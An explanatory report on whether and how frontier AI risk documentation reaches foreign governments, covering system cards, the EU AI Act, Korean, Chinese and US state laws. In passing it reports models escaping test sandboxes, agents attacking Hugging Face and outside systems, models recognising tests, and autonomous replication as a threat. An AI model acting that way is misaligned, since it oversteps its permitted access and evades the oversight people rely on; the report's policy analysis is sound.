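# Sharing frontier AI catastrophic-risk documentation with foreign governments and publics

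## The documents, and why other countries have a stake in them

Risk documentation for frontier AI records how a developer judged whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe and what it did to make that less likely. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for instance from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control over a model. EU law uses a broader term, "systemic risk". A handful of companies in a few countries write these documents, but the harms they describe could affect people anywhere. Governments and citizens elsewhere therefore have a practical interest in what they get to read, which law and custom have only begun to settle.

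### Four kinds of document

The developer itself writes all four of the documents that matter here.

The oldest of these documents is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that also tests models. Nine of the twelve are American or American-owned, and the others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. None of the twelve is Chinese.

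Most frameworks rest on if-then rules. The developer names a capability (helping a novice make a known pathogen, say), chooses tests that would reveal it, and commits to certain safeguards, or to a halt, if the tests detect it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, but most outsiders have only the documents to go on. Wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" makes it hard to predict what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

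A system card comes out with each new model and reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages and covers topics from weapons and hacking tests to the model's welfare. OpenAI also publishes system cards, and for GPT-5.5 it ran safety evaluations before deployment and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

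Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all of its models at a given date. These come out at intervals, so many models are released without a new report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation as of July 15. Its chapter on misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) bases its argument on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests as tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic removes some passages before publishing these reports. In the first report under version 3 of its framework, one entry in the contents list reads only "Appendix redacted".

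When developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI put a model on the EU market, they give a Model Report only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report describes the model, the systemic risks the developer identified, the measures it took, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The company responsible for a model in Europe may be a subsidiary. For example, Anthropic's provider there is Anthropic Ireland.

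### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model opens with findings on catastrophic risk, two of which matter most to readers abroad.

The finding on weapons uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model.

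Much therefore depends on the evidence about Mythos 5.1, which is mixed. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In a test of designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Biologists who worked through weapons scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found order-of-magnitude errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

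Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August risk report for the argument. Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company had described its risk assessment for an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". Anthropic said in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it changed the rating because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

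A health ministry official in Nairobi who read all this would learn that a model on general sale may help a science graduate produce a known agent, and that Anthropic relies on safeguards around the model to prevent it. She would then have reason to ask who screens DNA orders in her country. The card also contains findings unfavourable to Anthropic. When the company tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In longer conversations, it did worse than before on surveillance and influence operations, which a foreign interior ministry might care about more than anything else in the document.

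Neither weapons threshold refers to geography, so she has to work out for herself what "this model has CB-1 capabilities" means for Kenya. "Low" has no probability attached. Anthropic is not unusual in this, since Stelling and colleagues found no company that scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. She also cannot rerun the tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. For Opus 5.5 it also brought in outside evaluators, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among them. The company acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

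A finding of "not CB-2" in one system card may not be comparable with the equivalent finding in an older card, because Anthropic has changed its upper weapons threshold. The threshold used to be significant help to people trying to develop novel weapons. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework changed it to replacing scarce expertise, which is harder for a model to reach. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the system card for that model called the change a clarification, while the framework called it a revision. The August risk report does list an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

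### Documents, access to the model, and notice of an incident

Giving a government a document is different from letting it test the model or telling it that something has gone wrong. A document contains the developer's own account. Testing gives a government its own measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute gets these through voluntary agreements with developers, but other countries don't benefit from them until the tester shares them. An incident notice may contain very little about the model in general, and it is most useful in the first hours after the incident.

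*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes part of this distinction. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It describes information sharing as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust. Incident reporting, by its definition, starts with a defined event and goes only from the company to an authority, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that rules which confuse the two will do both jobs badly. For example, if joining a sharing group could trigger a duty to report, companies will say less in the group.

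The Mythos 5.1 card describes an incident during external testing in which a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The partner knew about it because it had access, but a foreign ministry with no other source would have needed a notice to learn of it before the card was published. The delay probably did no harm in this case. With a serious incident it could, and even the best system card would not replace prompt, direct notice.

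### Four readers

The home government (that of the country where the developer is based) can do the most with a risk document because it has authority over the developer that wrote it. It can demand the evidence behind a claim, pass a law or impose a penalty. States within a federation can do some of this too. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

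If a model is on sale in a foreign country, that country's government can attach conditions to the sale, as the EU does. If it is not, the government has little influence over the developer, and the information is useful mainly for domestic defence, such as patching hospital and power-grid software before attackers have a stronger tool, tightening controls on laboratory supplies, and watching for unusual outbreaks. The government can also raise concerns with the developer's home government, and it will be more persuasive with a specific finding than with general alarm.

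People in the developer's home country can vote, sue and lobby, and their journalists and researchers can search the documents for weak points. People abroad have no vote on the laws that bind the developer, but they still have some influence. Investors can use assessments of safety frameworks to judge their exposure, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Companies that build products on a model can look for faults they may inherit, and campaign groups can press for regulation. All of this works across borders if the document is public and people can read it.

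### Why a model is not like a power station

The French nuclear power station at Cattenom stands on the Moselle, a few kilometres upstream of Luxembourg and Germany. It poses a site-bound risk, meaning one that comes from a facility at a known place. Wind and water would spread contamination from a serious accident there, so planners can identify the countries likely to be affected and settle years ahead which ministries get the safety file and whom to call in an emergency.

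Harm from an AI model need not start where its developer or data centres are. Customers can use Opus 5.5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own platforms. The person misusing the model, the server running it and the victim may be in three different countries.

The problem is worse because models can be copied. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks include provisions on securing the weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and then no one can say where the model is.

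A model may also act over the internet without anyone directing each step. Some frameworks cover what METR calls autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns money to keep running. If the harm is a contagious disease, the model's location soon stops mattering because the pathogen spreads on its own. Stelling and colleagues observe that some of these harms could be irreversible or global, which would make it impossible to improve safety as older industries did, by learning from one accident after another.

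Every country is exposed to these risks, though some are more vulnerable than others. A state with heavily networked hospitals has more to fear from cyberattacks, and one with few laboratories may notice an outbreak late. An epidemic would reach even a country where nobody can buy the model, and which therefore has no contract with the developer and perhaps no regulator that has ever dealt with the company.

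### The reasons on each side

One argument for sharing the documents abroad is that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it, especially when they had no say in creating it. Governments also need time to build defences, and they cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of. More readers are also more likely to catch mistakes in tests that the developer mostly ran on its own model. Finally, a government that sees nothing of the risk assessment for a rival state's model may assume the worst.

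Sharing also carries an information hazard, the risk that true information does harm when it reaches someone who would misuse it. An attacker could learn how to use a model from a precise account of which step in making a weapon it helps with, and could use a detailed description of a safeguard to get round it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties or legal liability, and that over-sharing can leave recipients overwhelmed by unsorted material. Home governments may not want other states to learn what the strongest models can do, and control over what foreigners receive was at issue in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models.

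Sending the documents to every government would also give them to some of the states whose possible misuse of AI they assess. An older version of Anthropic's framework, which METR quotes, set its upper weapons threshold at substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". A government with such a programme would be among the recipients and would read the risk report closely.

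## Duties to governments of countries where a model is sold

The European Union has gone furthest in making risk documentation a condition of sale, whatever the developer's nationality. South Korea has a less demanding requirement, and China has an older rule that mostly concerns the content chatbots produce.

### When EU law reaches an American developer

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or for free. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model generally also counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own product and offers that product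 in the EU. A Californian company that opens a chatbot to users in Lisbon has therefore placed the underlying model on the market, even if it never sells the model separately.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached.

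The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or fine anyone until a year later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Until then, it relied on companies cooperating voluntarily. By May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had met with it four or five times about Mythos without offering access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

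### The representative and the file

Before selling a model in the EU, a developer based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate, under Article 54 of the EU AI Act. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54* summarises the representative's duties as checking that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeping a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years after the model's release. The representative must also answer the AI Office's requests. If it believes the developer is breaking the law, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

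The representative is meant to give EU regulators a contact within their jurisdiction. A developer that doesn't appoint one risks having its model restricted or banned, according to Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. A developer that sells through a European subsidiary, as Anthropic does, may not need a representative. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended much of the Act in July, left Article 54 unchanged.

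Article 53 requires the developer to write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and provide it "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The developer must therefore have the documentation ready, but doesn't have to submit it until an official asks. An annex sets the minimum contents, such as the architecture, the training data and the computation used. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluation methods and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

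Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to assess and reduce risks covers those "at Union level" that may stem from the development, sale or use of the model (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A developer could therefore meet this duty without considering how well Kenya or Brazil could cope.

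The public sees almost none of this documentation. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but confidentiality rules cover the information the Commission obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. Members of the public in the EU have no more right to see the safety documentation than people elsewhere.

### What the Model Report contains

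The duty to hand over a risk assessment at launch without a request comes from the Code of Practice, not from any of these articles. The Code is a voluntary instrument from July 2025, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined in 2025. The Code's timetable does not bind developers that haven't signed, but *Article 55* requires them to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

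A signatory first gives the AI Office its safety framework, within five business days of adopting it. The Model Report follows for each model and has to contain:

- a description of the model, including its architecture, capabilities and tendencies, the training method and the expected uses;
- the developer's reasons for going ahead, with the safety margin it left and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail;
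- the results of its risk assessment and an account of its safeguards and security;
- any reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- changes in the wider risk landscape that the model has brought about.

Signatories must always cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear harm; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each relevant evaluation, they include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. This goes beyond most system cards, where the developer chooses which transcripts to print. An official who sees random transcripts can judge to some extent whether a refusal rate or a hacking score means what the developer claims.

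The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the Code does not require advance approval. The AI Office may receive the report on launch day, when customers are already using the model. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. For a model released on September 1, 2026, the full report could arrive as late as September 22.

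After launch, the developer must update the report if it has grounds to think the report's reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office gets the full report, except for passages that the developer must remove under its national security law.

How much the office learns still depends heavily on the developer. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies must disclose information at steps specified in the Code but can decide for themselves what is relevant. Her clearest example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer could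 count refusals as failures, report a lower capability for a similar model, and comply just as well. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that companies would have to explain each one. This would help anyone comparing two reports, but it matters less for the AI Office, which can now go back to the company and ask.

### From a question to a fine

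The Commission's first tool is the request for information. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

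The Act's scientific panel can also prompt a request when it needs information for its work. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 independent experts by nationality, and they include citizens of the United States, China, Egypt and Australia. Members serve in a personal capacity and have signed declarations of confidentiality, so a Chinese or Egyptian member who sees something alarming in a file cannot tell their government.

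The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

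If the office finds something wrong, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding. Fines under Article 101 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% ceiling that press reports sometimes mention applies to practices the Act bans outright. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that a company can be fined for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

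For the models themselves, these articles provide for requests and access by technical means, but they do not let EU officials enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The Mondaq briefing describes interviews and inspections of premises only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as products a developer builds on its own model. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier companies, according to Martino Lena. For now, a developer with no European assets could refuse all requests and access, and the Commission's last resort would be to bar it from the EU market.

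### The requests of 2026

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv about it in an interview that appeared on August 26 as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. (Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, which is hard to square with that.)

One set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen would not name them, and said the Commission had left out some companies because it had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered three matters:

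- how the developers secure their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the recommendations they get back;
- how they monitor a model's use once it is on the market.

The other set dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal inquiries. This set has little to do with catastrophic risk, but here too the Commission made an informal approach before a formal demand.

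By then the agent incidents of the summer were public. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during separate tests. On October 14, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, relays Euronews' report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient before sending formal requests. The Next Web had not verified this independently, so Euronews is the only source for the claim that the office found the documents insufficient. The claim is plausible, given what Virkkunen said the following month.

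In Lisbon on November 9, she told four Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. On November 6, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* in Diário de Notícias, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

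Both companies had sent incident reports, but Virkkunen said that these did not give a full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, when journalists asked what came next, she said the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. The "investigation" in the October headlines therefore seems to have meant gathering information before any formal proceedings.

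Three months after it gained its powers, the best-equipped foreign regulator in this field was still asking how many incidents there had been. This may be partly because the companies did not know enough themselves. Virkkunen said that they sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and a duty to disclose cannot make a developer report what it does not know.

### A model that nobody in Europe can buy

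The summer's incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to testing. Much of the text supports them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before that point. On this reading, Article 55 does not yet cover an unreleased model, however dangerous it may be.

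A Commission official gave the opposite view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad interpretation to lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

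On its own, the official's argument looks weak. The Act applies to a model when its developer places it on the market, which is a commercial decision, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The Act has an effects-based rule for AI systems that covers foreign providers if people use the system's output in the EU, but it has no equivalent rule for models.

The Commission has better arguments, one of which is that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a piece written for hospitals, notes that the Act sets out procedures for such testing without giving a general definition of "real-world conditions". But those procedures suit a planned trial much better than an accidental escape.

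Another argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The Commission's guidelines treat everything from the start of the main training run onwards as one life cycle. A company that sells a model in Europe would then have to answer for what the model did during development. The notification rule supports this reading, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before training has finished.

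The Commission can also argue that the rules cover some models used only internally. Its 2024 questions and answers list conditions for exempting such models, including that the model has no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules cover models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might therefore be covered. However, the systemic-risk condition comes from a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

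Before any of these incidents, Wernick and Meding (2025) argued in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act's obligations could apply in many more cases than the AI community realises. They wrote mainly for researchers, about how easily research can fall outside the exemption. Their argument gives the Commission some support, but it does not settle the status of a model that a company has deliberately kept off the market.

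The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of this, and the answer probably depends on whether the model was on sale in Europe or kept in-house. If it was already on sale in Europe when it misbehaved in a Californian test, the developer can hardly rely on the exclusion for work done before release. Diário de Notícias names Opus 4.7 among the models in Anthropic's incidents, and if that model was on sale at the time, Anthropic would be in this position. The lawyers' doubts are strongest if the developer has kept the model in-house and it supports no product.

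A limited release to partners outside the EU can leave it unclear whether EU duties apply. Supplying a model to a bank in New York does not place it on the European market. But if the bank then lets its Frankfurt office use the model, the Commission could argue that the developer has supplied it for use in the EU, and the developer could respond that it dealt only with New York. Until someone tests this, a developer can delay most of its European disclosure by waiting to take on European customers.

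In 2026 the dispute had limited practical effect because the companies replied. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), and all the recipients of the August requests answered them. A company that expected its answer to hurt it would have more reason to use the lawyers' argument.

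### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duty applies to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and the implementing decree adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

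The Korean requirement is stronger than Article 53 in one respect, because companies must submit their reports without being asked. Meta, for example, has not signed the EU's Code. If one of its systems met the Korean criteria, it could have to report to the Korean ministry on its own initiative but give the EU its documentation only on request.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it has at least 1 trillion won in total annual revenue (very roughly $700 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of a million Korean users. The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results. The penalties are much smaller than Europe's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. A fine of that size would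 matter little to a frontier developer, which is more likely to comply because it wants good relations with the Korean government and Korean customers.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are older and have a different purpose. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the mainland public a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover services that are not open to the public in China.

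The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others concern discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. Assessors ask the model sample questions and check that at least 90% of its answers are acceptable. A Chinese official who reads such a filing will learn much more about whether a chatbot stays within the censorship rules than about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

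OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they have no risk documentation to file there, and the Chinese government has to rely on their public system cards. A Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as an American one. If the model has systemic risk, these duties apply even when the developer publishes the weights for free download.

### Countries without such a law

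Most governments have no equivalent of Article 53 or of the Korean submission, but they can still use their general powers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month until it had added privacy notices and controls. Many countries outside Europe have data protection laws modeled partly on Europe's. Such laws can require a company to explain what it does with personal data, but they give regulators no obvious right to the results of a bioweapons evaluation.

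A government that buys AI services can also require disclosure in the contract. A health ministry, for example, could require its supplier to provide its latest risk report and to warn the ministry when the assessment changes. This works only if the supplier wants the government's business enough to agree, and the obligation lasts only as long as the contract.

A small country has limited power to compel disclosure by law. If complying costs a developer more than it earns in the country, the developer can block users there, and its duty to disclose ends when it stops selling. The country is still exposed to the model's risks, and its government has lost its only leverage over the company. A small state acting alone therefore has to keep the cost of compliance low.

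Developers could probably most easily meet a demand for a document they have already written. A developer that has written a Model Report for the EU could send the same report to Kenya's government with almost no extra work. The EU's confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive the report and do not stop the developer from sharing it. But no law requires the developer to do so, and it may worry about trade secrets, leaks or the views of its home government.

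A small state can also gain leverage over developers by being part of a larger market. Malta has around half a million people and could not have made OpenAI answer questions about its security by itself. As an EU member, it benefits from the Commission's powers, and a Maltese expert sits on the scientific panel. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can take on EU market rules through the European Economic Area. African or Southeast Asian states could in principle do something similar by agreeing on one common file and one office to receive it, so that a developer leaving Kenya would also have to leave its neighbours.

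Any of these countries would then need people who can evaluate the file. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and less well on technical evaluation and on verifying what companies claim. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A ministry that lacks technical evaluators could obtain a safety report and have nobody who can judge whether its virology tests were sound.

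## Home-country laws and company pledges

A government that cannot compel a developer to hand over a safety file can still read what the developer must publish under its home jurisdiction's laws. Most frontier developers are American. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have. Legislators wrote these laws for their own states' residents, but developers post much of the required material on public websites.

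### What developers must publish in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect in January 2026. The archive entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold South Korea uses, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

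A large developer must publish its safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company with lax thresholds complies if it publishes and follows them.

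A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must also publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way for people to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card. Because the Act requires only summaries, Anthropic could legally make its 200-page cards much shorter.

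The Act's definition of catastrophic risk may be its most useful part for the health ministry official in Nairobi. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition has no geographic limit, so deaths in Kenya count the same as deaths in the United States. The EU's Article 55, by contrast, concerns risks "at Union level".

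The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which matters more abroad than in the United States. A developer's published assessment therefore need not cover American intelligence agencies lawfully using its model against another country's networks. Some foreign governments may consider this the most likely way for the model to harm them.

SB 53 also applies to some releases that fall outside EU law. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A developer that supplies a model only to a bank in New York must therefore publish a transparency report by the day it does so, even though it has not placed the model on the European market. The EU's AI Office, like anyone else, can then read the report online. A developer can avoid publishing a report by keeping the model in-house or by giving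 it to outsiders only for testing.

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban protects readers everywhere, but those abroad cannot enforce it because only California's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

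### What California keeps confidential

A company does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Foreign governments might want these summaries more than anything on the developer's website, because a company may use its strongest model internally for some time before anyone can buy it.

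The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. A separate provision allows the office or the Attorney General to send incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the state Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. The provision does not mention the summaries, so the law does not expressly provide for sharing them even with the federal government.

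SB 53's list of domestic recipients suggests that the office cannot freely share reports with foreign governments, since the list would otherwise have little point. However, the provision is permissive ("may transmit") and does not forbid sharing with anyone else. A foreign government's best chance of seeing an incident report is for the federal government to receive it and decide to pass it on, which SB 53 neither prevents nor requires.

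From 2027, the office will also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. If the report becomes public, other countries could learn roughly how often incidents occur, but not which models were involved.

California may still change the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI called for stronger safeguards in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. Neither proposal would add a foreign recipient for the documentation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. One of those choices is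 probably how much detail to expect in a "summary", since foreign readers will see the same summary as Californians.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The three laws use the same thresholds for computation, revenue and catastrophic risk. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York a threshold of 100 people, but the final text has 50.)

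| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who may get incident reports from the state | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
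| Who may get internal-use summaries from the state | No one listed | "Other governmental entities" | No one listed |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York has opened its registration portal, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Each large developer must give its name, offices, main owners and three contact persons, who answer inquiries from the state's new AI office "or other governmental entities". New York will publish a list of the registered developers but leave out the contact details, so a foreign ministry will not be able to find them there.

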